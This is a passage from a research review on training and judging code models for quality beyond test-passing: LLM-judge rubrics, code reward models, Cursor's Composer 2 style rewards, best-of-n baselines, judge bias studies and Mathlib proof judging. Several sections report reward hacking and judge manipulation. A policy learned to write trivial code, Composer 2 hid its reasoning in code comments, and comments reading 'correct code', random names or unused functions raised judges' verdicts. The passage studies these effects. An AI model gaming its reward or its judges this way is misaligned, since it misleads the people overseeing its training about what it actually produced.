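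A second experiment started from a stronger version of the agent, which solved 48% of the tasks, while the judge model could solve only 43%. The agent solved 46.8% after training on attempts chosen by tests alone, and 50.6% when the judge also helped choose them. A judge may therefore help a model that is better at the task than the judge is.

However, the judge could see the correct patch, so it could tell which files mattered and favor actions that led to them. Huang and colleagues credit part of the improved efficiency to this. The main comparison doesn't show how much the rubric would achieve without the patch, so it is uncertain how well the method would transfer to tasks with no known solution.

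Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, went further by using such judgments in reinforcement learning, with the policy as its own judge. After each group of attempts, the policy compares pairs that had the same test result and picks the attempt that shows better debugging. A statistical model turns these comparisons into scores, and scores near the average count as zero. In the main version, a passing attempt receives 1 and a failing one receives between −0.15 and 0.15, so no failure can outscore a pass. A group in which every attempt fails can therefore still produce an update, which it could not do under a pass/fail reward.

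This judge also saw the correct patch. After 400 training steps, Qwen3-14B solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% for a baseline trained the same way but without the comparisons. Random bonuses of the same size did not reproduce the gain. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the difference was 1.1 percentage points, less than the baseline's variation between evaluation runs.

Wu and colleagues wrote a second rubric, for successful attempts, that comes closer to code quality because it favors targeted fixes over brittle or unnecessary changes. Adding it to the rubric for failures did not raise accuracy further, and the main version leaves it out. But accuracy may be the wrong measure for such a rubric. Like Huang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues report how many tasks their agents solve and how the agents behave along the way. These results do not establish whether a maintainer would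 find the patches easier to read.

### Learning the score from developers' edits

A judge needs a rubric because it hasn't been trained for the particular job. The alternative is a trained reward model, which reads a task and a program and returns a single number. It is trained on pairs of programs in which one is known, or assumed, to be better. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) built a family of these models for code, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each can score correctness, speed, memory use, security, or readability and maintainability, depending on the criterion named in its instructions.

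Many of the pairs come from GitHub, where a commit records a file before and after a change. Several language models check that each commit has one clear purpose, such as improving style, and the version after the change counts as the better one. With bug fixes, contest solutions and programs containing deliberately inserted errors, the training set has more than 350,000 pairs. The core of the training objective maximises

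log σ(r_better − r_worse),

where each r is the model's score for one program and σ converts the difference into a probability. If the better program scores two points higher, σ gives 0.88, meaning that the reward model puts an 88% probability on its being the preferred one. Additional terms in the objective keep the scores from growing too large and preserve the model's ability to write code.

The largest model chose the better version in 87.6% of about 1,500 readability and maintainability pairs. The best existing reward model in the comparison, which has more than twice as many parameters, did so in 75.5%. Some models that reason in words before giving a mark did far worse. One with 14 billion parameters, built to follow written rubrics, was right on only 25%. Guessing would get half right, so ties presumably counted as errors. Paul and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to the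 coarseness of written marks.

The test's design somewhat favored Themis. Most of the test pairs came from commits that Paul and colleagues had collected and filtered in the same way as Themis's training pairs, although from different projects and later dates. The other models had not been trained on pairs prepared this way.

Learning one criterion also helped the model judge others. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 71.1% on readability pairs when trained only on those pairs, and 86.1% when trained on all five kinds. Code that is more secure or less buggy apparently has something in common with code that developers consider more maintainable, at least in their commits.

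Paul and colleagues present Themis as a practical source of rewards, but their main experiments measure how well it ranks existing programs. They do not train a policy on its scores. They also tested the models on pairs containing tricks meant to deceive a judge, and the largest chose correctly 81% to 83% of the time. But those pairs compare correct code with incorrect code, so they do not test whether the readability score can be fooled. A policy in training would have many thousands of chances to fool it, and would produce programs unlike any commit in Themis's training data.

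### Style rewards in a commercial model

Cursor's report on Composer 2 describes style rewards at a much larger scale, though it is a developer's account and not a controlled experiment. Composer 2 starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor rewarded solutions that work and added what it calls auxiliary rewards for coding style and communication. It also penalised habits that annoy users, such as creating a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished.

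During training, Cursor watched for unexpected behaviour and occasionally added rewards to correct it. At one point the model began writing long passages of step-by-step reasoning, which it would normally keep separate, in code comments. Tests can't catch this because comments don't change what a program does, but a maintainer would have to read or delete them. At another point the model stopped using any tool except the terminal.

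Cursor doesn't explain why the reasoning moved into comments. Its reward also included a length penalty, which rose quickly at first and then more slowly, so extra effort was penalized more on a short task than late in a long one. The penalty gave separate weights to thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls and other quantities. If thinking tokens were weighted more heavily than the tokens used for editing, reasoning inside a comment would have been penalized less. This is only a possible explanation, since Cursor doesn't give the weights.

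The Composer 2 report's account of these rewards also leaves out most of what another developer would need to repeat the work or judge its effect. It includes no rubrics, no weights for the style score and no ablations, which are comparison runs that each leave out one component. It does not specify whether a judge, a reward model or static analysis produced the style score. Composer 2 did much better than its predecessors on Cursor's own benchmark, but that improvement reflects all of its training, and none of it can be attributed to the style rewards. The account does show that a developer with a commercial product thought such rewards worth using and had to keep adjusting them while the model trained.

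### Training compared with picking the best of several programs

A simpler way to get better code from a model is to generate several programs and keep the one that scores highest. This method, best-of-n sampling, needs no training. If a technique can't beat it, users could have gotten the same improvement by using the same computing power to generate more programs.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, October 2026) makes this comparison for many techniques. It reviews 628 studies of methods for improving the quality of generated code, then re-runs a selection of the methods under common conditions. Kadam, the sole author, used language models to help with screening and data extraction and reports checking every decision.

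Of the 628 studies Kadam reviewed, only 70 measured any aspect of quality besides the one their method was meant to improve. Among studies that reported a gain on their target, correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower in about a quarter and was not reported in nearly three in ten. Kadam also found that optimising a single automated score encouraged gaming, including policies that learned to write trivial code, as in the early REAL runs.

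In the widest comparison, Kadam ran 66 prominent techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Fifty-one beat a single ordinary attempt on their main target. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the 95% interval, and 22 did worse than best-of-n. If all 66 had equalled best-of-n, chance alone would have put one or two above such an interval.

A smaller comparison tested ten techniques, some of which involve training, on four models. Best-of-n picked one of several attempts using a score based largely on an analyser's findings. The training techniques beat best-of-n beyond the 95% interval only on the number of issues counted by the analysers they used. They had no clear advantage on measures the techniques had not used, such as complexity and judges' marks. A method in which the model repeatedly revises its code to satisfy an analyser also beat best-of-n only on the number of issues its analyser counted,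 and a judge gave its code lower marks on all four models.

The preference that Robeyns and Aitchison found among human experts still holds, because they compared a model trained with the quality score to one trained without it. They did not test whether the experts would have liked the control model's code just as well if the library had picked the best of its attempts. Even if the experts had liked both equally, training could still be the better choice, because best-of-n has to generate every candidate each time someone asks for a program, which took four, eight or sixteen calls in Kadam's tests. The trained Qwen model generates one program per request, and its programs are shorter on average.

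The gains from training may also depend on model size, and they may shrink in a model that already writes better code. Kadam found that weaker models gained more in absolute terms, and most of the training experiments used models that were small even at the time. The agents in the experiments on grading steps solved less than 51% of SWE-bench Verified, while the leading system solved 97% by September 2026, according to Kadam. Among thirteen current models, the more capable ones tended to write more maintainable code.

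In Kadam's experiments, almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ scores of the two models that were most accurate to begin with. The largest drop, 9.94 percentage points, came from the method that revises code to satisfy an analyser. No technique had a clear effect on problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. Kadam concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+, whose problems have probably leaked into training data and on which the strongest models already score close to the maximum. High starting scores can't explain the loss in *CodeUltraFeedback*, where the model solved fewer than half of the problems.

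Best-of-n selection can make the chosen programs less correct, even when no model has trained on the score used to choose them. On both Gemma models in the smaller comparison, where the score was built around an analyser's findings, the chosen programs passed fewer hidden tests as the number of candidates grew.

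## Do judges reward what developers value in code, or what looks good?

Training on a judge's scores improves code only if those scores match what developers want. The *CodeUltraFeedback* experiment gives reason to doubt that they do, because its two judges disagreed about how much the same training had improved the same model. Other studies have compared judges with developers directly, or changed how a program looks to see whether the judge's verdict changes. These studies evaluated judges on existing code, and none trained a policy on the verdicts.

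### Predicting developers' choices

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) used choices people made while programming, about 500 from each of three settings. In completion, an editor offered two ways to continue the code at the cursor, and the programmer inserted one. In editing, the programmer highlighted some code, described a change and picked one of two edited versions. In chat, the programmer typed a request and chose between two replies, each containing code and explanation.

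Mittal and colleagues showed the same material to 13 judges and asked which response was better. Seven were general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, four were models trained specifically to judge, and two were reward models. The prompts asked for an overall verdict and contained no rubric, so the results measure general preference, not just readability.

The language-model judges evaluated every pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. This exposes position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of its place in the order. A judge that always picks the first response will agree with developers about half the time without comparing the code, but it will choose a different response when the order is reversed. The accuracies below cover only the pairs on which the judge chose the same response both times.

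| Setting | Best judge | Judge's accuracy | Other people's agreement with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 66.7% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 70.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the best judges beat chance by 6 to 18 percentage points. The last column shows how often the majority of a group of human raters agreed with the developer who made the choice. This is a rough ceiling for the judges, because the raters also didn't know what else the developer wanted from the project. In chat, the best judge was close to it.

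The human ceiling is very rough because it is estimated from 30 pairs per setting. Its 95% interval is about 49% to 81% for editing and about 66% to 93% for completion. Even for completion, where the gap is widest, the interval just includes the best judge's score.

Leaving out inconsistent verdicts also inflates some judges' scores. Atla Selene 1 has the top chat score when they are left out, but it matched the developer on only 24.4% of all chat pairs. The two figures imply that it gave a valid and consistent verdict on little more than a third of the pairs. GPT-5 mini was more usable in chat, with an accuracy of 65.6% on its consistent pairs and 57.6% on all pairs. The prompts told every language-model judge to avoid position bias.

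The earlier studies that *Bias in the Loop* (2026) summarises were more encouraging. Judges tracked human scores fairly closely on tasks such as translating and summarising code, although the results varied with the model, task and prompt. Success on standard benchmarks doesn't seem to carry over to everyday programming. Skywork Critic scores 93.3% on RewardBench, a general test of judges, but agreed with programmers on only 56% to 63% of its consistent pairs.

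### What judges and developers give weight to

To explain the disagreements, Mittal and colleagues compiled about ten rubric items for each setting. GPT-4o described differences between paired responses, three engineers explained their choices on a sample of pairs, and a model merged both sets. GPT-5.1 then marked which response in each pair did better on each item, or marked a tie.

A statistical model, logistic regression, estimated how much each item influenced the choices:

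log-odds of choosing response A = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + …

Here sᵢ is 1 if response A does better on item i, −1 if response B does and 0 for a tie. The weight βᵢ measures how strongly item i affects the choice when the other items stay the same. Mittal and colleagues estimated one set of weights for the developers and another for each judge, then subtracted the developers' weights from each judge's. For example, GPT-5's weight on code explanation in chat was 0.355 higher than the developers'. Since e^0.355 is about 1.4, an advantage on that item multiplied GPT-5's odds of choosing a response by a factor about 1.4 times as large as the factor for developers.

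Across all the judges taken together, eight items had significantly different weights. Mittal and colleagues discuss five of them:

| Setting | Item | Judges' weight compared with developers' |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Code matches the intended behaviour and logic | Higher |
| Completion | Code is explicit and clear | Lower |
| Editing | Code is explicit and clear | Lower |
| Chat | Reply explains the code clearly and in detail | Higher |
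| Chat | Solution shows technical creativity and detail specific to the problem | Lower |

In completion and editing, the judges gave too little weight to clarity. One completion task was to count, for each day, how many days in a row a stock's price had been no higher than it was that day. One candidate set the first day's value on a separate line and started the loop at the second day, while the other looped over all the days. The developer inserted the version with the separate line, but five of the eight judges that gave a consistent verdict preferred the other.

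The evidence from chat comes closer to supporting the suspicion that judges reward what looks good. Mittal and colleagues report that judges preferred longer explanations of code, while people preferred shorter ones. This resembles verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to score longer outputs higher regardless of quality. The preference appeared even though the prompt told judges to ignore length. But the rubric item combines clarity with detail, so the regression doesn't show how much of the extra weight judges gave it was due to length alone.

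These results suggest that a judge's overall verdict is a poor reward for readable code. A policy trained on it might learn to explain more in the surrounding text without making the code clearer. Asking the judge about the code's clarity separately would stop it from trading clarity off against other qualities, but wouldn't guarantee that it recognises clear code.

Some of the individual differences are probably noise. Mittal and colleagues found 35 significant gaps in 390 comparisons (13 judges on 30 items). Even if every judge had used the developers' weights, 95% intervals would have flagged about 20 by chance. The test for single judges also treats the developers' weights as exact, although they are also estimated, from about 500 choices per setting.

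Gaps that recur across judges are more convincing. In completion, all five judges with a significant gap on clarity gave it too little weight, and in chat, all four with a gap on explanation gave it too much. However, an error in the estimate for developers could still shift every judge's gap in the same direction. The evidence is mixed in editing, where DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B gave clarity too little weight and Skywork Critic gave it too much.

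From the completion data, Mittal and colleagues kept only cases in which the programmer chose the second suggestion, because people may accept the first one they see while barely looking at the other. The remaining choices are more deliberate, but they may not represent programmers' usual preferences. A choice made while writing code also doesn't show which version will be easier to maintain a year later.

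### Experts who disagree about style

An overall choice is hard to predict because it mixes many considerations. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tried to separate four of them: commenting, modularity, computational complexity and readability. They gathered 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ on one of these properties. Three experts from a group of 73 rated each pair from 0, a strong preference for one program, to 5, a strong preference for the other.

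The experts often disagreed, with two experts' ratings of the same pair differing by 1.74 points on average. The gap was smallest for readability, at 1.49, and largest for commenting, at 1.93. One pair contained two copies of a Fibonacci function, one with comments on nearly every step and the other with few. Two experts preferred the copy with few comments, and the third strongly preferred the other. The readability instructions in *CodeUltraFeedback* reserved the top mark for comprehensive comments, a preference that experienced programmers don't all share.

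Five models rated the same pairs, and most chose the ends of the scale far more often than the experts did. The exception was GPT-5 mini, whose ratings had nearly the same spread as the experts', especially for readability. But on a typical pair, its rating was 1.85 points from the experts' average. A judge can therefore seem well calibrated across a whole dataset while being wrong about individual programs, which matters in training because the reward depends on individual judgments.

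Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer, at 1.49 points from the experts' average. But an average hides disagreement, so this doesn't mean the model agreed with the experts better than they agreed with one another. If three experts rate a pair 0, 0 and 5, their ratings differ by 3.3 points on average, but a judge that answers 2 is only 0.3 points from their mean.

Mokhova and colleagues also compared models' stated preferences with their choices. They asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then between two programs that fitted the descriptions. GPT-5 mini picked the program that matched its stated preference 25% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Flash 35%. Random choices would match about half the time, so these three models tended to pick against their stated preferences. Qwen3-8B matched in 90% of cases, but it never picked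 the same program when the order changed, so its apparent consistency came from position bias.

Someone writing a rubric therefore can't assume that a model will reward the code style it says it favours. The experiment is less informative about judges with explicit instructions, because a model that contradicts its own stated preference for sparse comments might still correctly apply a criterion for them.

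### Newer judges and a narrower question

Judges appear more capable when they assess only a program's readability. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, CoReEval, validated language models for this task using 1.4 million evaluations by ten models.

Mittal and colleagues tested judges from 2025 or earlier. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, used newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They made production code harder to read in 13 different ways and checked whether the readability score fell. The score GPT-6.1 Sol gave fell in about 95.5% of the Java cases and 92.7% of the Python cases.

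In one of their examples, a short function for finding the day of the week hides a table of month offsets inside a string of characters. All five developers gave it the lowest readability rating. Four established readability models, which rely largely on patterns learned from rated code, placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles of all the programs in the comparison. The language model DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, identified it as hard to read.

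The test on altered code checks only whether a judge's score falls, but training also depends on how far it falls. Wang and Barr report that frontier models overrate code with subtle defects because they rely on a high-level summary of the program and fail to weigh several faults together. The test also covers only changes that make code worse, whereas training rewards a policy for changes that raise the score.

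Wang and Barr's alternative uses language models to measure code without asking for their opinion. A linear formula combines eleven measurements, such as the length of the longest line and the number of operators per line. Five of them use surprisal, which is

s = −log₂ p,

where p is the probability a language model gives to a piece of code after reading what comes before it. A name with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1024 has 10. In one of their examples, names that suited their context had the lowest surprisal per byte, while vague, misleading and scrambled names had progressively more. The formula therefore responds to how well a name fits, and a developer can see what each measurement contributed to the score.

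The formula's correlation with human ratings averaged about 0.63 across six sets of programs, compared with about 0.54 for the strongest alternative. A correlation of 1 would mean it ranked the programs exactly as people did, so even the best method leaves much of the variation in human ratings unexplained. The formula trailed GPT-6.1 Sol on the altered code, by 1.7 percentage points in Java and 5.1 in Python.

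### Changing how code looks but not what it does

Comparisons of judges with developers show that they disagree but don't isolate the cause. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) looked for causes experimentally in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution per problem, and removed all comments from the code. Six language models were told to reason step by step and then judge whether each program was correct.

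Moon and colleagues altered each program in six ways that did not affect its behaviour. Three added a comment about the program or its author, and a fourth added comments describing the wrong task. The fifth replaced the variable names with random 24-letter strings, and the sixth inserted a function that the program never calls. An ideal judge would give the same verdict after every change. The first row of the table shows how often four of the judges accepted incorrect Python programs as correct, and the other rows show how much each alteration changed that rate, in percentage points.

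| Alteration | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 36.5% | 19.3% | 16.5% |
| Comment says "correct code" | +12.1 | +11.7 | +15.4 | +25.4 |
| Comment implies an expert author | +2.3 | +3.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Comment implies a beginner | −7.9 | −4.3 | −6.1 | −1.4 |
| Comments describe the wrong task | −19.4 | −13.0 | −4.8 | −9.5 |
| Variable names become random letters | +7.7 | +11.7 | +11.7 | +1.6 |
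| One unused function added | −4.1 | +6.7 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

The self-affirming comment had the largest favourable effect, although it contained no information about the program. Claims of expertise had much less effect, and its direction was inconsistent for Claude and Llama. The comments with negative figures also made judges reject correct programs, so those figures aren't improvements. GPT-4o accepted 84.7% of the correct Python programs in their original form, but 60.5% when comments described the wrong task.

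Random names led to more favourable verdicts in 80% of the combinations that Moon and colleagues tested. To test the effect of length, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the Python programs with names of 1 to 48 random letters. Compared with the original human-chosen names, one-letter names made the verdicts harsher, while names of two or more letters made them more favourable, and this effect grew with length.

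Unused functions had a similar effect once there were enough of them. With six unused functions, Gemini accepted 55% of the incorrect programs, up from 36.5%. These programs were about four times as long as the originals, so this is the clearest sign of verbosity bias in judging code itself. However, Moon and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent sophistication.

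Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced the average shift on incorrect programs from 8.4 points to 4.1, but also lowered its accuracy on the original programs from 71.6% to about 67%. Gemini remained almost as susceptible to the comment that declared the code correct. A judge of readability would have no comparable test cases to write.

All six judges are now old, and newer ones may resist these tricks. But the experiment shows that a judge can reason through a program step by step and still be swayed by features irrelevant to the question.

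### Readability scores when names and comments change

Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, made similar alterations but asked about readability. They took 12 Java classes, which are self-contained units of a program, and made three altered copies of each. They removed the comments from the first copy, replaced the variable and method names in the second with the names of vegetables and spices, and fixed the faults in the third that SonarQube, a static analysis tool, had found. Nine language models each scored the originals and the altered copies ten times, on a scale from 0 to 100.

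For comparison, they used an older readability classifier that had learned from human ratings. The average changes in score over the 12 classes for that classifier and two of the models were:

| Scorer | Comments removed | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1% | −12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −4% | −54% |
| Older classifier | −13% | −3% |

The language models responded to what the names meant. The older classifier's output hardly changed, because the new names were dictionary words that resembled one another, and SonarQube reported no change. The models wrote 1,080 short explanations for each version of the classes. Complaints about poor names appeared 4 times for the original code and 890 times after the names were replaced.

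This result contrasts with Moon and colleagues' finding that judges favoured random names. Judges that take nonsense names as a sign of correctness may still give code with such names a lower readability score. The two experiments used different models, programs and names, so they don't prove that the wording of the question made the difference, but they give reason not to assume that biases about correctness carry over to readability.

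Removing comments had surprisingly little effect. Scores fell in fewer than 40% of the combinations of model and class, and rose in nine combinations. In one class, representing the months of the year, more than 60% of the lines were comments. Removing them cut the file from 526 lines to 177, but seven of the nine models left its average score unchanged, so those seven were not simply rewarding the class for having many comments. The code may have been clear enough without them, or the models may have given too little weight to documentation that programmers need. Simões and Venson had no human ratings of the altered code to decide between these explanations.

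Fixing the faults that SonarQube had reported didn't reliably raise the readability judge's scores either. Most scores stayed the same, and the rest fell about as often as they rose. A policy that learns to satisfy a static analyser may therefore score little better with a readability judge, and neither score alone shows whether a maintainer would agree with the analyser or the judge.

### Separating bias from a real readability signal

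When the question is correctness, a changed verdict after a new name or comment is plainly an error. When the question is readability, names and comments are part of what the judge is supposed to assess. The same change can be a mistake under one question and the right response under the other. The tangled `order_total` function shows how the expected answers differ:

| Change to the function | Correctness verdict should | Readability score should |
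|---|---|---|
| `m` becomes `is_member` | stay the same | rise |
| `m` becomes 24 random letters | stay the same | fall |
| A true comment explains `t - 5` | stay the same | rise |
| A comment gives the wrong discount | stay the same | fall |
| A comment says "clean, readable code" | stay the same | not rise |
| Six unused functions appear | stay the same | fall |

A shift in the readability score is therefore not evidence of bias until we know how the change affected readers. Scores fell after Simões and Venson introduced vegetable names, which looks reasonable. A fall after a misleading comment would also seem reasonable, although Moon and colleagues correctly count it as an error in their experiment.

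One way to demonstrate bias is to increase a feature gradually and check whether a judge's preference keeps growing after readers stop benefiting. The experiment with name lengths only partly does this. Gemini's verdicts kept becoming more favourable as random names grew to 48 letters, and such names seem very unlikely to help any reader. But Gemini was judging correctness, and no human read the programs. A convincing version would use meaningful names of increasing length, ask the judge about readability, and measure how quickly programmers understood the code.

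Mittal and colleagues compare judges' weights with those of people choosing between the same responses. They found that, in chat, judges valued detailed explanations more than developers did on average. Because it includes this human comparison, the finding is closer to evidence of bias. However, their regression gives each item one fixed weight, so it can't locate a point at which more explanation stops being useful.

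False or empty comments offer a sharper test, because an increase in the score can't be a response to useful information. The effect of the comment "correct code" shows bias in judgments of correctness. If such praise also raised readability scores, a policy could learn to add it to every program. Neither study tested this. Moon and colleagues didn't ask about readability, and Simões and Venson removed comments but didn't add false ones. A lower score for code with a false description is harder to interpret. The judge may have noticed the mismatch, or it may have followed the comment and misunderstood the code. Its explanation, or its answer to a question about what the code does, could help to distinguish the two.

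A rubric with separate criteria can also be tested without knowing how much readers benefit. Changing only the names in a program should affect the score for names, but not the score for duplicated logic. Mokhova and colleagues found signs that unrelated qualities can influence a judgment when they examined 20 cases of disagreement about computational complexity. GPT-5 mini sometimes chose the less efficient program because of comments or apparent simplicity.

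It is unclear whether Simões and Venson's data also show spillover from names to structure. Praise for the code's structure appeared 1,030 times in the explanations of the original classes and 599 times after the names changed, although the structure was the same. But complaints about structure also fell, from 125 to 74. The explanations were limited to 450 characters, so the models may have used the space to complain about the names instead. Separate scores for names and structure would show whether the new names changed how the models judged structure.

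The test that looks for a point of diminishing returns is difficult to apply because readers don't all reach that point together. In the Fibonacci example, one expert strongly preferred a comment on nearly every step and two others did not. A judge that rewards heavy commenting would match the first expert's preference and look biased to the other two. The person writing the rubric has to decide whose preferences the score should represent before anyone can measure the bias.

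## Can a judge tell a good formal proof from one that merely compiles?

Mathlib makes it easier than usual to decide whose preferences a judge of formal proofs should represent. Its community has published what reviewers look for, and its public history shows which versions of a proof reviewers sent back and which they accepted. Researchers have used these records to test judges. The evidence comes from scoring proofs that people or models had already written, not from training a policy on the scores.

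### What Mathlib's reviewers ask for

A contribution to Mathlib must compile, pass automated tests, and get the maintainers' approval, according to the mathlib community's *How to contribute to mathlib*. The community's *Pull Request Review Guide* lists the questions reviewers consider, roughly from easiest to hardest. The list begins with style and documentation, followed by whether the material is in the right file, whether it could obviously be better, and whether it advances the library. New reviewers can comment on the first two or three of these, but judging the last generally takes several months of experience.

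Mathlib's naming rules help users guess what a lemma is called. The guide's example of a clumsy name is `inv_is_unit_times_self_eq_1`, for a lemma that the library calls `IsUnit.inv_val_mul`. According to the guide, though, a lemma may have several suitable names. An automatic check can confirm that a definition has a docstring, but a human reviewer has to decide whether the docstring is accurate and useful.

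The harder questions are about how a proof fits into the rest of the library. Reviewers check whether Mathlib already has the result, perhaps in a more general form under another name. For example, new users often think Mathlib has no vector spaces, because it covers them under the more general notion of a module. Reviewers also ask whether a statement is general enough for its expected uses, and whether the author could split a long proof into supporting lemmas.

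Reviewers also consider the choice of tactics, the commands that carry out steps of a Lean proof. They welcome highly automated tactics when these make an argument easier to follow. They accept "golfing", which means making code as short as possible, if the proof stays readable, and they are less strict about this for trivial results.

*MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a Mathlib roadmap that identifies the review queue as the main constraint on the library's growth, with roughly 300 pull requests waiting and a median wait of about two weeks.

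### A valid proof with unhelpful names

*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (Tan, 2026) gives a detailed example of valid Lean code that an expert considers poor. The conjecture is about lists of n whole numbers that sum to zero. In September 2026, Tom Adamczewski published a Lean disproof for n = 4, written mostly by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Tan added the disproof to a library written entirely by hand, confirmed its validity, and then criticised particular lines of the original code.

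The disproof uses several polynomials, and the code names each one. The first three definitions are:

```lean
def a (u : ℤ) : ℤ := u
def b (u : ℤ) : ℤ := u - 8
def c (u : ℤ) : ℤ := u ^ 2 + 20 * u + 280
```

The symbol ℤ stands for the integers. The function `a` returns its input unchanged, so a reader who sees `a u` has to look up the definition to learn that it means `u`. The names also complicate the proof. The tactic `ring` proves equations by rearranging algebra, but it can't use the definitions of `a`, `b` and `c` until another step substitutes them for the names. Tan writes the short expressions out in full and names only a long one.

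In the shop's function, the name `SHIPPING_FEE` showed the reader what the 5 was for. The name `a` isn't informative in this way, but a judge that rewards code for having many small named parts might still score the version with `a` higher.

Another of Tan's criticisms shows that the norms can conflict. The model-written code defines its central quantity using Mathlib's general machinery for limits, but Tan prefers a more elementary definition that is easier to use in later proofs. A judge told to reward use of the library could reasonably prefer the model's definition. Tan is also a committed critic of model-written formalisations and is comparing one with Tan's own work, so other experts might not agree with every point.

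### How ProofJudge works

Caldwell built ProofJudge to assess proofs by Mathlib's norms. Its five scores cover:

- library leverage, or how well the proof uses existing results
- automation fit, or whether its tactics suit the task
- structural clarity
- statement quality
- Mathlib's conventions

The judge can use up to twenty tool calls to search Mathlib as it stood before the proposed change, and must then give its scores.

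The test consists of 218 pairs, each from a different pull request. A pair contains the first version of a theorem or other declaration and the version that Mathlib eventually accepted. The judge scores each version without knowing that the other exists, and succeeds if it gives the accepted one a higher score. Caldwell tuned the rubric on a separate set of 123 pairs, then ran six judges three times each on the test:

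| Judge | Prefers the accepted version | 95% interval | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% | 73.6–88.2% | $1.39 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | 69.3–81.2% | $0.19 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 70.2% | 63.4–77.3% | $0.14 |
| Inkling Small | 69.3% | 60.2–77.8% | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.7% | 60.6–77.1% | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.5% | 56.0–71.6% | $0.03 |

Every judge scored above the 50% expected from guessing, so each detected some difference between accepted proofs and first attempts. The best judge would be expensive to use in training. At these prices, scoring 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems would cost about $111,000 with Claude Sonnet 5 and $2,300 with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

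In one of the pairs, the theorem is about closed maps, which are functions that send closed sets to closed sets. It states that such a function remains closed when restricted to the points it sends into a chosen set `s`. The first version proved this from scratch, although Mathlib already had the result. The accepted version replaced the argument with one line:

```lean
H.restrictPreimage s
```

Here `H` is the assumption that the original function is closed, and the rest of the line applies the existing result to it. While scoring the first version, the judge searched the library, found the existing declaration, quoted it and lowered the score for library leverage. All six judges marked the first version down in every run.

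Caldwell argues that pattern matching and linting (automatic style checks) couldn't have done this. That seems right, but Lean has other tools. The mathlib community recommends that reviewers who suspect a duplicate try `exact?`, a tactic that searches for an existing result that proves the statement. It works only some of the time, but it might well have found this one. A training run could use it to penalise some duplicated results without a judge.

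### Noise in the verdicts

When Caldwell reran the judges on the same pairs, each changed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. Coin tosses would change half. A judge that changes nearly half its verdicts can still beat chance on average. For example, if a judge preferred the accepted version with probability 0.635 on every pair, two independent runs would disagree on about 46% of the pairs (2 × 0.635 × 0.365).

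The noise also makes it hard to tell whether a change to the judge has helped. When Caldwell repeated a comparison that left out part of the system, one run gave a p-value of 0.34, which is weak evidence of any effect, and another gave 0.006, which most researchers would call significant. A developer who tested the change only once could have drawn either conclusion.

If the judge's verdict on two proofs that both compile flips during GRPO training, the update could favor the worse proof. Caldwell suggests reducing this noise by giving each of the five qualities its own judge and by adjusting the number of tool calls, but hasn't tested either idea.

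### What the accepted versions can and can't show

Caldwell used Claude Sonnet 5 to choose the pairs by searching past pull requests for significant differences between the first and final versions. The same model ranked first among the judges. The test was less likely to include important revisions that the model didn't identify as significant, which may have made it easier for that model than for the others.

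Claude Sonnet 5 also had to exclude revisions that only satisfied a linter or that involved a new declaration. Splitting a long proof into reusable lemmas normally creates new declarations, so the test probably contains few examples of it, even though Caldwell describes it as the most critical thing reviewers look for. The test is more informative about duplicated results, awkward tactics and poor statements.

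An accepted version may also differ from the first in ways that a judge can detect without assessing quality, such as being shorter or having a fuller docstring. Caldwell compares the judges only with chance, so we don't know how well a simple rule such as "prefer the shorter version" would have done. Mathlib is public, so the judges may also have been trained on some of the accepted proofs.

Xie and colleagues tested a related ability and got much worse results. They collected 15,895 versions of Mathlib pull requests that passed the build checks. Mathlib accepted about 72% of them. For the rest, the author later revised the code or the project never merged it. Each system used an eight-part rubric to decide whether a version was ready to merge, without seeing the reviewers' comments.

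Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was tested with GPT-5.4 on a balanced set of 1,000 versions. Even with the results of automatic checks and the author's description, it recognised 92% of the versions that were ready but only 12% of those that weren't. That averages 52%, while approving everything would score 50%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a smaller model without access to the repository, recognised only 2.3% of the unready versions in the full dataset.

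The two tests measure different things. A judge that scores a first version 7 and the accepted version 8 passes Caldwell's test, but if it approves anything above 6, it will approve both. GPT-5.4 mini preferred the accepted version in 69% of Caldwell's pairs, so Caldwell's use of newer models is unlikely to explain the contrast with Codex. Some of the unmerged pull requests may also have failed for reasons the code doesn't show, such as an author losing interest.

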